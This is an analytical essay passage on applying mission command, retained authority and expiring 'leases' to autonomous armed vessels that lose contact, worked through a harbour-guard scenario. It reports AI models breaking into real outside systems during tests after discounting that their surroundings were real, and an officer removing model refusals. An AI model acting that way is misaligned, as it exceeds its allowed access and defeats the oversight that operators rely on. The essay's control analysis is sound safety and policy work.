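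*Mutual trust* means that commanders rely on subordinates to do their jobs, and subordinates use their initiative because they expect support if they make an honest mistake. A1 doesn't need that reassurance, so only the commander's confidence in the vessel matters here. This confidence may grow with experience. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) cites a survey in which troops who direct air strikes considered drones riskier than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. However, confidence gained by working with a connected vessel may be misplaced once the vessel loses contact.

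*Shared understanding* means that commander and subordinate see the situation and the problem in much the same way. The Army calls it perishable and tells people to keep communicating to maintain it, which A1 and the command post could not do after 10:00. A human skipper might have wondered what the people ashore had learned since then, but designers would have to program A1 to allow for the possibility that they had learned something new.

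*Commander's intent* states the purpose and the desired end state briefly enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. Its readers must be able to work out what the commander would want in cases the text does not mention. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* argues that AI systems cannot yet interpret intent accurately. That claim is too broad for current language models, which can restate a purpose in other words and plan many hours of work towards it. It is harder to know whether they will keep to its limits when circumstances change.

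*Mission orders* state the result and leave the method open. They can be short because the Army leaves out anything its standing procedures cover or the force commonly understands. An order to A1 has to include rules that a human crew would already know, such as not firing on a lifeboat, so it must be longer than a human crew's order even if it leaves A1 free to choose its own route.

*Disciplined initiative* is the duty to depart from a plan that no longer fits, while still serving the commander's intent. The Army requires this of subordinates who cannot reach their commander and says that, when in doubt, they should act if the intent allows it. The rule depends on someone who can tell that the plan has stopped making sense, but A1 can respond only to what its sensors and software detect. Acting when in doubt is a dangerous default for an armed machine, and it fits badly with the stop-or-ask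 rule in the 2023 US directive.

Hepworth and colleagues think *risk acceptance* suits machines because machines can quantify risk. But calculating a risk is different from accepting it. A1's software may estimate a 10 per cent chance that a boat has people aboard. Only a commander can decide whether that risk is tolerable, and because communications in the harbour are jammed, the commander has to decide beforehand.

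### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Hepworth and colleagues make the main case for extending mission command to machines. They argue that a standard that depends on a person's ability to intervene fails when the communications link fails, but that a commander can set a purpose and limits in advance and let the machine work within them.

A fictional evacuation illustrates how a machine can act on a stated mission without new orders. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle, with orders to put concealment ahead of speed and to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour of 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour without waiting for a reply, and the commander approves after hearing about it.

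This outcome is sensible for a choice of route, but the vehicle relaxed a limit because it could not reach the person who had set it. If A1 applied the same rule to its weapon, an enemy could loosen the vessel's limits by jamming its communications. A commander therefore has to mark which limits a machine may relax. An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point makes the related point that commanders cannot use a system with confidence if they cannot limit what it may do.

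Bunker doubts that mission command transfers so easily to machines. According to the Association of the United States Army, he argues in his paper that the doctrine deals solely with humans waging war, and that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand honour or self-sacrifice. A court also cannot try a machine.

Supporters reply that commanders remain responsible for whatever they delegate, as American doctrine already requires. Hepworth and colleagues add that people make a chain of decisions before any machine goes into action. These are good arguments about who should stand trial, provided the commander could reasonably foresee what the machine would do.

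A clearly stated mission does not replace the subordinate's conscience. Human subordinates can refuse an unethical order, and Dash Dalrymple warns in a 2024 thesis, summarised in Air University's *Mission Command*, that delegating decisions to AI may remove this check. Developers do train language models to refuse some requests, but those refusals offer little protection against an owner who can remove them. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer who wants the military to command AI agents as subordinates, strips out refusals that get in the way of the mission. Nichols suggests that military engineers could do the same if officials then tested the altered model.

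Another objection is that a machine, like a person, may follow the words of an order and miss its unwritten purpose. Captain Bill Shafley, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, complains that commander's intent in naval operations is seldom understandable, let alone usable. The German generals who cited orders "to destroy the enemy" understood what their superiors wanted but ignored it. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that designers give the machine constraints and preferences similar to those that shape the commander's decisions.

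Recent incidents with language-model agents show why those constraints need to cover the order's assumptions. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nichols mentions three such cases, and Anthropic's September assessment covered four. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. An instruction to stop if the premise of a simulation proved false might have changed the outcome, and it would have been easy to include.

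Nichols reports better results from agents that work within their commander's intent even when they cannot reach him. But these agents are a hobby project, run in a basement to find underpriced computer hardware, and nobody else audits them. Nichols would also exclude physical force from the first military trials, so even this enthusiastic case for machine subordinates does not cover A1's job.

Identical machines can also make identical mistakes. One soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, as Nichols observes, but every agent in a force may run on the same trained model. If A1, A2 and A3 share recognition software that mistakes a certain kind of launch for an attack boat, A2's agreement with A1 adds almost no evidence. Uniformity does have advantages. Hill and Niemi point out that coordination is harder among human officers because they vary in ability and so interpret the same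 situation differently. Engineers who find a flaw in one copy can also correct all of them, but they cannot send the correction to a jammed vessel, so the harbour guard would keep a shared flaw for the full 40 minutes. Using software from a different supplier on nation B's vessels would give some protection.

These arguments favour giving A1 a purpose and limits, as mission command does, but less freedom to reinterpret them than a good officer would have. Hill and Niemi predicted that automating tactical units would move meaningful control up the hierarchy. An order of this kind does that, because the commander decides in advance what a lieutenant would otherwise decide on the spot. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for this purpose, modelled on the medical directives in which patients say what doctors may do if they can no longer answer for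 themselves.

### Writing the order for the harbour guard

A human crew could work from one sentence, such as "Keep attack boats out of the harbour and keep civilians safe," but software needs that sentence broken into parts it can check. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language (2022)* describes an attempt to automate the first step, translating plain language into goals and constraints. The software was trained on more than 1,000 examples of strategies for the board game Risk.

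One way to settle conflicts between goals is to give each goal a numerical weight. In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano propose building intent into software through constraints and weightings, so that slow-changing elements such as policy persist while the system adjusts its quick reactions to circumstances. They offer no test results.

Weights are risky for anything a commander means to forbid. Suppose designers assign a penalty of 100 to harming people and a penalty of 20 to letting an attack boat succeed. A1's software estimates a 10 per cent chance that a contact has people aboard. Firing then has an expected penalty of 10 (10 per cent of 100), and holding fire has an expected penalty of 18 (90 per cent of 20), so A1 fires. The commander may have thought that a weight of 100 amounted to a ban, but with these weights A1 would fire whenever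 the estimated chance of people aboard was below one in six.

The order below therefore keeps prohibitions separate from goals.

| Part | Wording for the harbour guard |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep attack boats away from the quays and ships so that people can go on using the harbour safely. |
| Ranked goals | 1. Stop attack boats before they reach a quay or a ship. 2. Keep the channel open to civilian traffic. 3. Track and record every contact. 4. Preserve the guard vessels. |
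| Prohibitions | Do not engage a craft that shows signs of people aboard. Do not exceed this vessel's share of the six engagements. B1 and B2 do not engage without a B operator. |
| Assumptions | This vessel's position is accurate. Its cameras can see well enough to detect people. No report places a rescue craft in the approaches. If any of these is false, permission to engage ends, but the vessel goes on watching and recording. |
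| Conflicts | A prohibition overrides every goal, and a higher goal overrides a lower one. If the vessel's data are too poor to check a prohibition, it holds fire and tries to warn or block the craft. |

The safety of people is a prohibition because it would not work as a ranked goal. A vessel that strictly ranked safety first could never fire, since any engagement in a harbour carries some risk to someone, while a vessel that ranked it lower could sacrifice people to stop a boat. The ranking is still useful for ordinary conflicts between goals. If A1 can stop an attack boat only by lying across the channel, it blocks the channel, because stopping the boat ranks above keeping traffic moving.

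Each assumption needs a test that the vessel can run alone. To check its position, for example, A1 can compare its satellite fix with the radar distance to the breakwater. If the two disagree, it holds fire. A failed assumption cancels only the permission to engage. The rest of the order stands, so that A1 keeps recording when the people ashore most need a record.

The rule for conflicts reverses the Army's advice to act when in doubt. A human officer who hesitates can lose a battle, but the commander in this harbour has decided it is better to let one attack boat through than to sink a launch with people aboard. Another commander, guarding an ammunition ship in a closed port, might reasonably choose differently.

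### How A1 could obey the order and defeat its purpose

Suppose contact 7 was the rescue craft, a launch with its crew inside a closed cabin. At 10:25 it is heading fast for the quay with casualties on board. A1's position is accurate, and its cameras are working but show nobody on deck. A1 has used none of its share of the six engagements and has received no report of a rescue craft. Its software classifies the launch as an attack boat, so A1 fires. It has followed every line of the order but attacked the people the order was meant to protect.

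Two of the lines are flawed because they count missing information as evidence of safety. Before 10:00, "no report places a rescue craft in the approaches" was a reasonable test, because the command post would have reported any such craft. After 10:00 no report could arrive, so the condition stayed true whatever happened in the harbour. "Signs of people aboard" has the same weakness, since a crew that the camera cannot see counts as absent. A human skipper with the same order and a dead radio would probably realise that the lack of a report did not mean the approaches were clear.

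A better order would let A1 engage only if it had positive evidence that the craft was uncrewed, such as a hull too small to hold a person, and only if the command post had recently confirmed that no rescue craft was in the approaches. With that wording, A1 would have held its fire at 10:25 if the last confirmation had expired. But an enemy could then stop the guard from firing by jamming the link until the confirmation expired, or by using attack boats large enough to carry a crew. The commander has to choose between a greater risk of firing on a crewed craft and a greater risk of letting an attack boat through.

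## Deciding which authority the system keeps, and for how long

Retained authority is the set of actions a system may still take on its own after losing contact with its commander. If A1 may fire only when the command post has recently confirmed that the approaches are clear, someone has to decide how long each confirmation remains valid. The commander also has to decide what A1 may do after the confirmation expires, because a vessel that may no longer fire can still move, use its cameras and loudspeaker, and block a channel. The commander has to decide this separately for each action, because a single instruction to carry on or stop would apply the same rule to the camera and the gun.

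### Sorting what a vessel can do

The designer first lists every action the vessel can take. Besides steering and firing, the list has to include less obvious actions such as switching on a radar (which reveals the vessel's position), passing a target's position to B1, erasing its memory before an enemy captures the vessel, and self-destruction. Combinations of actions matter too. Burak Oktenli warns in an article for the Modern War Institute that steps which each look permissible can add up to serious harm. For example, if A2 blocks one side of the channel and B1 the other, a civilian launch may only be able to get through by heading straight towards A1, whose software may classify that course as an attack.

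The designer then asks four questions about each action. Can anyone undo it? How much harm does it do if it is wrong? How much harm comes from waiting for contact to return? How quickly do the facts that justify it go out of date? For the harbour guard, the answers might look like this.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Harm of waiting | How long the facts last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
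| Steer and avoid collisions | Usually | Low at slow speed | High | Seconds, but onboard sensors renew them |
| Record and report | Not a transmission | Low | Moderate | The record keeps its value |
| Warn or block a craft | Yes, unless they collide | Moderate | High | A minute or two |
| Fire on a craft of an approved class | No | Very high | High | Minutes to hours, depending on traffic |
| Fire on a boat an operator selected | No | Very high | High | Until the vessel loses track of the boat |
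| Search for new targets and attack them | No | Very high | Low for a guard force | Minutes |

The system can keep permission to take an action that does little harm and can be undone until it runs out of fuel. It should lose permission to take an irreversible action as soon as it loses contact, if waiting would do little harm. Firing on an incoming boat is a harder case, because both a mistake and a delay can kill people. Permission to fire needs a time limit based on how fast the facts go out of date.

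A mechanism separate from A1's recognition software should enforce these limits. An enemy who can shape an AI model's inputs can often change what the model treats as permitted, so Oktenli recommends enforcing limits outside the model, at the point of action. On A1, a simple controller could cut the firing circuit when the time limit passes, regardless of what the rest of the software outputs.

### Six levels of retained authority

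The lowest level of authority a vessel can keep is to *navigate and survive*. There is little reason to remove it, because a boat that stops dead in a channel is a hazard. But the Ukrainian drone that reached Constanța was probably still navigating, so even this level needs an outer boundary, beyond which the vessel shuts down its engine and makes its weapon safe.

*Sensing and reporting* harms almost nobody, and the people ashore will need the record. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar downgrade, in which an agent loses the authority to act but may still analyse and recommend. The main argument against reporting is that every transmission helps an enemy find the vessel. A1 could record continuously and transmit only when it detects someone in danger or has a good chance of getting through.

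A vessel that may *warn and obstruct* can sound a siren, hail a boat or block its path. This level deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a boat's response to a warning helps show whether it is hostile. The crew of a launch will probably answer or turn away, while an attack boat probably won't. But blocking a fast boat can cause a collision, obstructing a rescue craft may delay urgent help, and an enemy can use decoys to draw the guards out of position.

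With authority to *defend against a pre-approved class*, A1 may fire on any uncrewed attack boat heading for the quays, including one that appears after the link drops. No lower level lets it fire on such a boat. The US Navy gave similar authority to CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979 that listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo without further human involvement (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). The risk was very low because there were no civilians at that depth and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A harbour offers neither protection, and no person has looked at the particular boat A1 is about to hit. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes fixing the area, period and target classes before such a mission, so that authority ends at those limits whether or not command can reach the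 system.

If A1 may *engage a pre-selected target*, a person chose that boat before contact failed. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes between weapons that make the final selection within narrow limits set by people and weapons whose autonomy takes over when the link fails. A1 would be finishing an attack that a person started, which is easier to defend. But civilians may come alongside the target, and the permission has to end when A1 loses track of it. Commanders should also watch for operators who select everything in sight because they expect jamming.

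Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues against requiring live supervision at either of these levels. One American bomb releases 40 small munitions that strike within seconds, so supervising each would take 40 operators. Work thinks a blanket rule could push commanders towards less precise weapons. His argument is persuasive for an attack that lasts seconds, but much weaker for a vessel that has been out of contact for 25 minutes in a working port.

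Each of the two levels is stricter than the other in one respect. Defending against a class of targets leaves more of the choice to the machine but can confine it to the harbour entrance, while attacking a selected boat involves more human judgment but may take the vessel far from the harbour. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats a change between such levels as lateral, because it narrows authority in one respect and broadens it in another. Ranking the levels on a single scale from most to least safe would therefore be a mistake.

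The widest authority is to *select new targets*, by searching for them or by deciding that an unfamiliar kind of craft counts as hostile. An enemy can quickly change the design of its boats, so a fixed list of classes may miss some. The columnist in The Cipher Brief imagines an order to find and destroy targets in a defined area, but only in intense fighting with no civilians present. The LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon of this kind, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but according to Work, defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. They rejected it even though it would not have had to operate in a harbour's traffic. A guard force has little need to search for targets, and its vessels should not have this authority when out of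 contact.

From 10:00, Nation B's vessels may only warn and obstruct, because they may not fire without a Nation B operator. Nation A's vessels can keep the authority to defend against the approved class for a limited time, within each vessel's share of the six engagements.

### Permissions that end by themselves

A suitable time limit for this authority is a lease, a permission that expires at a set time unless it is renewed. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) used this method to let workstations keep local copies of files without using outdated ones. A workstation with a 10-second lease on a program can rerun its local copy during that time without contacting the server, but must check with the server once the lease expires. If someone wants to install a new version before then, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If it can't reach one of them, it waits until that lease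 expires.

The later version of the Andrew file system in effect gave workstations permissions that never expired and relied on the server to notify them of any change. If a notice could not get through, the server allowed the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using old data until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. A1's original permission to fire also never expired. The shore could withdraw it only by radio, and at 10:20 the radio was jammed.

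Under a lease, A1's permission would run from its last authenticated contact, the last message it could verify as genuine. That message should include a person's confirmation. If a computer ashore renewed the lease automatically every minute, a renewal would show only that the radio worked, and renewals could continue even if no officer had looked at the harbour for an hour.

Both sides also need reliable clocks. Gray and Cheriton shorten the holder's term by the message's travel time and an allowance for clock error. The dangerous faults are a slow clock on the holder and a fast clock on the grantor, since either can leave the holder acting on a permission that has expired by the grantor's clock. An enemy who spoofs A1's satellite receiver might slow its clock as well as falsify its position. A1 should therefore count the minutes on its own timer, since even an ordinary quartz timer drifts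 by only a second or two a day.

The command post must treat the permission as live until its expiry time, plus an allowance for clock error and for A1 to finish any attack it has begun. If the lease ends at 10:30 and staff ashore revoke A1's authority at 10:20, they know that A1 may still fire for about ten minutes if it can't hear them. They can try to hold the rescue craft out of range until then or send it by another route. Officers who take over from a destroyed command post can borrow Gray and Cheriton's rule for restarted servers and assume that every vessel still holds the longest lease anyone could have granted.

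A lease gives weaker protection in the harbour than it does between computers. A file server can hold back a change until the lease ends, so the workstation never acts on old information. A commander may be able to delay a rescue craft but can't delay a fishing boat that has lost its engine, so the lease can only limit how long A1 acts on old information.

Shorter leases limit how long a vessel keeps its authority after losing contact. They needed little traffic in Gray and Cheriton's system, where a 10-second lease cut the checking traffic for an unshared file to a tenth of what checking at every use would need. At sea, however, each renewal is a transmission that an enemy might locate, and a lease shorter than an ordinary radio dropout would disarm the vessel several times a day.

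### Why A1's lease lasts 30 minutes

The right length depends on how quickly the commander's approval stops fitting the facts. Suppose that, on average, once every 315 minutes something happens in this harbour that would make the commander withdraw the approval, such as a rescue launch putting out. The figure is invented, but a real command post could estimate one from its logs. If such events occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one has occurred *t* minutes after the last contact is:

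p(t) = 1 − exp(−t/315)

That chance is about 3 per cent after ten minutes, 7.6 per cent after 25 and 12 per cent after 40.

Suppose a wrong engagement counts as a loss of 20 and a missed one as a loss of 2. Only the ratio matters. If A1 fires, the expected loss is 20 × p. If it holds fire, the expected loss is 2 × (1 − p), because holding fire is a mistake only if the approval still fits the facts. Firing is better while 20p is less than 2(1 − p), which means while p is below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Under the formula, p reaches 1/11 after 315 × ln(11/10), or 30 minutes.

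A1's authority to fire therefore expires at 10:30. This lease would not have prevented the engagement of contact 7 at 10:25, but it would have cut the time in which A1 could act against the 10:20 revocation, from 20 minutes to ten.

Other costs give very different leases.

| Cost of a wrong engagement | Cost of a missed one | A1 stops when p reaches | Length of lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 9.1% | 30 minutes |
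| 25 | 2 | 7.4% | 24 minutes |
| 40 | 2 | 4.8% | 15 minutes |
| 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3 minutes |
| 20 | 4 | 16.7% | 57 minutes |

If the commander had set the penalty for a wrong engagement at 25 instead of 20, A1's lease would have ended a minute before A1 fired. It would be hard to justify to an inquiry why either number was better than the other. The 100-to-20 penalties considered earlier for A1's order have the same ratio as the last row and would have kept A1 armed for the whole outage.

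The assumption of a steady rate is also doubtful. An enemy is likely to jam just before attacking, and attacks bring out rescue craft, so the facts probably change faster during jamming than on an ordinary day. If they changed once an hour on average, the 30-minute lease would shrink to less than six minutes. The U.S. Navy's fleet warfare manual, *NWP 3* (2021), quotes Vice Admiral Henry Mustin's instruction to keep challenging any assumption about the enemy that makes the problem easier, and a steady rate is one such assumption. The formula is too cautious in another respect, because it treats every engagement as wrong once anything relevant has changed, even if the change is a rescue launch leaving from another quay and the target is still an attack boat.

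*Decision Age* (2026), a paper on how the age of information affects military decisions, suggests showing operators a track's age divided by the age at which it is no longer good enough to act on. A ratio below one means the track is still current. By that measure, A1's approval was at 0.83 when A1 fired. The paper also proposes making delegated authority depend on such a limit and recording the age at each decision as evidence of due diligence. It calls the choice of limit a policy question, which is right, because engineers can't calculate how many missed attacks would be as bad as sinking one lifeboat.

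Many people would object to asking that question at all, because a person's death can't be counted as ten missed attack boats and a number may make a moral choice look like arithmetic. Commanders have long had similar doubts about formulas. Admiral Ernest King, who led the US Navy in the Second World War, wrote in 1944 that calculating risk "is not reducible to a formula".

The best reply to this objection is that legal limits come first. A1 may not fire on a craft it has identified as civilian, whether at 10:01 or 10:31, and if the expected civilian harm would be excessive, the attack is unlawful however wrong engagements are weighed against missed ones. Within those limits, the calculation can only end a permission that would otherwise continue. A commander who declines to state a ratio still applies one. With the same harbour records, picking a one-hour lease by instinct means treating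 a wrong engagement as less than five times as bad as a missed one. Writing the ratio down lets other people argue with it. The objection still applies to anyone who treats the 30 minutes as a finding, because it is a judgment that a named commander should sign.

### How human forces deal with silence

Air defence crews already work with simple levels of authority. The U.S. Army's 2022 manual on short-range air defence describes three weapons control statuses, which a commander sets for a particular area and time. Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a proper order. Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

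An unidentified craft may be fired on under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A1's first order allowed it to fire on a boat that showed no signs of people. That is uncomfortably close to weapons free, although the commander probably meant weapons tight.

When an Army unit loses all communications with its headquarters, it makes its own decisions under the latest published rules of engagement. This rule is weaker for a machine because the rules of engagement may be hours old. The Army's right of self-defence is also poorly suited to machines, since it applies under every status and covers equipment as well as troops. A1 has nobody aboard, so its commander should leave out the self-defence exception and accept the loss of a boat.

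Navies often use command by negation, which allied navies call command by veto. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-32*, the American doctrine for joint maritime operations, a subordinate acts without delay and keeps the senior commander informed, and the commander steps in only to stop something. This suits ships that are spread out and face fast attacks, and it depends on planning the force's responses beforehand, as the harbour guard must.

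It also counts silence as consent, which makes sense only while the superior can hear what is happening and object. At 10:25, A1 would have heard nothing whether the command post approved, objected or had been destroyed. Under a lease, silence counts as consent for 30 minutes and as refusal after that. The doctrine relies on mission-type orders for operations where an enemy restricts or denies communications.

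American presidents faced a harder version of the problem in the Cold War, because a Soviet attack on Washington might have killed everyone with the authority to order a nuclear response. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) published documents showing that President Dwight Eisenhower approved predelegation instructions in late 1959. These let a few top commanders use nuclear weapons when there was no time or no way to get the president's decision.

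Eisenhower spent a long time narrowing the wording of his instructions. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reports that he wanted to make sure nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The instructions described particular kinds of major attack, and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. The authority lasted only until commanders could reach the president or a successor. Another National Security Archive release records his concern that commanders might pass the authority further down without his approval. A 1957 draft in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report. A harbour commander could copy most of these limits, including the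 ban on passing authority down, so A1 should not be able to hand its permission to another vessel.

The instructions were still dangerous despite their careful wording. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to President John F. Kennedy, warned that a subordinate who could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Two years later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Kennedy nevertheless left the instructions in place, and in March 1964 President Lyndon Johnson renewed them on McNamara's recommendation. Presumably they worried more that, without the instructions, one strike on Washington could paralyse the force.

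Predelegation gave commanders more authority when communications failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to try every available means of contact to find out whether an attack had occurred. He could assume that one had only after establishing that communication was impossible. Copying that inference in A1 would be a serious mistake, because anyone with a jammer can cut off communications. The Joint Chiefs could also count on senior officers to doubt what they were hearing, and aircrews might still be recalled before they reached the target, whereas A1's gunfire can't be recalled.

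Each new British prime minister handwrites identical letters to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, for use if an attack has destroyed the government. According to Forces News, the letter is believed to give one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgment, or join American or Australian command. The commander first has to establish that the government is gone, but transmitting a question would reveal the submarine's position. According to Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is whether the BBC's morning radio news programme has been off the air for several days.

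These letters of last resort suggest that a force should check several independent signs before it draws conclusions from silence. A1 could listen for civilian marine radio and broadcast stations, which would help it distinguish local jamming from a wider disaster. But the British procedure can take days, and A1 may have only minutes. The instruction "Use your own judgment" also requires a recipient capable of judgment.

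Secrecy is another difference. tompashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that in July 2026 the Ministry of Defence told a freedom of information requester that it held nothing on the options and that superseded letters are not kept. That may suit nuclear deterrence, but an inquiry into contact 7 would need a record of A1's exact permissions at 10:00.

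### When jamming alone disarms the force

Predelegation and the British letters exist partly so that an enemy gains nothing by cutting off the commander. A lease weakens that protection because it can expire while the link is still jammed. If A1 must stop firing at 10:30 and the jamming lasts until 10:40, an attacker who knows the rule can send boats in during those ten minutes. If the permission ended as soon as the link failed, the attacker would have all 40 minutes. One jammer could then stop every vessel from firing at once, which would give any enemy who knew the rule a good reason to get one.

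Lengthening the lease doesn't remove the incentive, because an enemy who can jam for longer can wait for it to expire. But a strong jamming signal that lasts half an hour gives the defenders time to locate and attack its source. Intermittent interference is harder to locate, as Oktenli observes in a second article for the Modern War Institute, but any gap long enough for one renewal restarts A1's 30 minutes. The commander can also vary the lease at random between, say, 20 and 30 minutes, so that the enemy can't time an attack for when it expires.

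A better defence is to make renewals hard to block. Each renewal is a short authenticated message, sent every half hour, so a link far too weak for video can carry it. Operators on shore could send it by signal lamp, by laser or through a crewed boat that comes within range. Britain takes a similar approach with its submarines. Gower's *United Kingdom* describes the multiple paths and frequencies, with fallback systems, that keep the prime minister able to order a missile launch.

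The commander can also make the facts change less often. If civilian skippers know beforehand that they must stay out of the approaches when jamming starts, fewer will be there at 10:25. Doubling the average time between relevant events, from 315 minutes to 630, doubles the lease to an hour without changing the value placed on anyone's life.

Some outages will outlast any lease. Oktenli's second article accepts that if jamming narrows a weapon's permissions, an enemy will jam to create a sanctuary. But he argues that keeping full authority on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes instead that the vessel keep a useful minimum of functions in degraded conditions, such as navigating, tracking, repositioning and relaying data. For the harbour guard, that minimum should include obstruction, so that after 10:30 A1 can still put itself between an incoming boat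 and the quay. If the boat explodes against A1 a mile out, nation A loses a vessel but the attack fails. Five vessels can't block ten boats this way, so a port that expects a massed attack also needs a floating barrier, or a crewed guard boat with an officer who can decide on the spot.

Letting A1's authority grow during an outage, as the nuclear commanders' authority did, would be worse, because an enemy could then expand it by jamming the harbour just as a ferry came in.

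Oktenli's rule for losing and regaining permissions is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A vessel should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, but one clean position fix or a brief return of the link should not restore it. Otherwise an enemy could use pulses of interference to switch the vessel between firing and holding. Depending on the mission, Oktenli would require sustained evidence, independent confirmation, fresh operator input or some combination. Once A1's lease has expired, fresh approval from a person is the sensible requirement, because a person can give it when the link is working. If the first good signal at 10:40 automatically restored A1's authority, A1 could fire again before the 10:20 revocation reached it.

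## Agreeing the terms among allies

When A1's lease comes up for renewal, the officer on watch at the joint command post may be from nation B. That officer can renew the lease only if nation A has delegated that authority to the post, because the five vessels still belong to two governments.

### The powers nations lend

NATO's main doctrine publication, *AJP-01*, uses "full command" to mean a nation's complete authority over its own forces, from combat orders to administration. Full command exists only within a country's own services. Nations lend coalition commanders narrower powers, which the harbour guard's command post might use like this.

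| Power | What it allows | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Operational command | Assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces | Move nation B's pair of vessels to another task |
| Operational control | Direct forces on specific missions, usually for a set function, time or place | Have the pair guard this harbour until Friday |
| Tactical command | Assign tasks within a mission that a higher authority has set | Have the pair watch the northern approach tonight |
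| Tactical control | Direct local movements in detail | Turn B1 to port to clear the channel |

A coalition commander normally receives at least operational control. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), commanders can delegate part of the authority they receive but never more than they received. The same limit has to apply when they delegate to a machine. Nation B never gave anyone the authority to fire its vessels' weapons without a B operator, so the command post has no authority to let B1 do so by changing a setting. To prevent a technician from making that change by mistake, B1 could reject any new permission that lacks nation B's digital signature.

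Operational control doesn't include the power to use parts of a unit separately. If nation B lends its two vessels as one unit, the command post needs nation B's agreement before it stations B1 with A1 and B2 with A3. Splitting the pair is safer, because two B vessels cut off with only each other could not fire at anything.

No nation has given one vessel command over another. The nearest model in doctrine is coordinating authority, whose holder can require others to consult but can't compel them to agree. Disputes go to a higher authority, which neither group could reach during the jamming. If A1 asks B1 to block a boat and nation B's rules forbid it, B1 has to refuse, so A1 needs a plan that doesn't depend on B1 agreeing.

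Allies sometimes disagree about command terms. France attached a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.2*, on land operations, because the text doesn't mention the land commander's operational control of assigned forces. Two staffs can resolve such an ambiguity by telephone, but allies need to agree on a single answer beforehand if software will check whether an order came from someone entitled to give it.

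### Caveats, treaties and secrets

If the harbour guard were a NATO operation, its rules of engagement would come from the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat. Any commander may request a change, but only the Council can authorise it, so the command post could not have widened the rules at 10:05 even with a perfect link.

Each country can then add national caveats, and NATO wants contingents to tell commanders about them early. Early notice matters more with machines. A human crew that declines a task can explain why over the radio, and the commander can send someone else. A1 may not be able to get such an explanation, so if its software doesn't already hold nation B's caveat, it may leave an attack boat to B1 because B1 is closer, even though B1 will not fire.

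Self-defence is also hard to agree on. NATO's rules don't limit the inherent right to it, but countries interpret the right differently, and some don't allow deadly force to protect property, which includes uncrewed vessels. If two men in a dinghy tried to tow A3 away, one ally might permit its vessel to fire as a last resort, while another would have it sound a siren and accept the loss.

Treaties also bind allies unequally. The European Convention on Human Rights binds Britain, France and Germany but not the United States or Australia, and it can require an effective investigation when a state's forces kill someone. Britain, France, Germany and Australia have joined the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. Members of that convention may fight alongside a country that uses these weapons, but they may not expressly request their use when they alone control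 the choice of munition. An automatic message from a member's drone asking for the fastest available strike could come close to such a request, so the message format needs a field listing weapons the sender may not request.

Secrecy limits what allied systems can share. A camera image can reveal how good the camera is, and a recognition model can reveal which targets it was built to find and which it misses. American arms-export rules cover technical data as well as hardware. A 2024 exemption eased these rules for Australia and Britain but excluded a list of technologies. Allies often avoid these problems by sharing a conclusion without the evidence for it. B1 would then receive "contact 7, civilian" from one of nation A's vessels, with no picture and no way to check the label.

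### Allied policies on human control

British policy uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which campaigners favour, but its test is nearly as flexible as the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide that involvement by supervising live or by setting the system's operating limits beforehand. The ministry's 2024 rulebook, *JSP 936 Part 1*, bases the policy on "meaningful human control" exercised through such involvement. The ministry declined to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it thinks most concepts could succeed or fail depending on choices made during their development and use. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, write that the new British government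 has recently become more committed to its ambitions for military AI.

France draws the line at weapons that can change their own rules. In 2021 its defence ministry's ethics committee rejected these fully autonomous lethal weapons, but accepted weapons with some autonomous functions if commanders set the targets and the limits of time and area. The parties that formed Germany's government in 2021 rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control, and Germany has worked with France on a proposal to ban such weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons. Neither position makes clear whether a vessel is outside human control if a person set its limits 25 minutes ago and nobody can reach it now.

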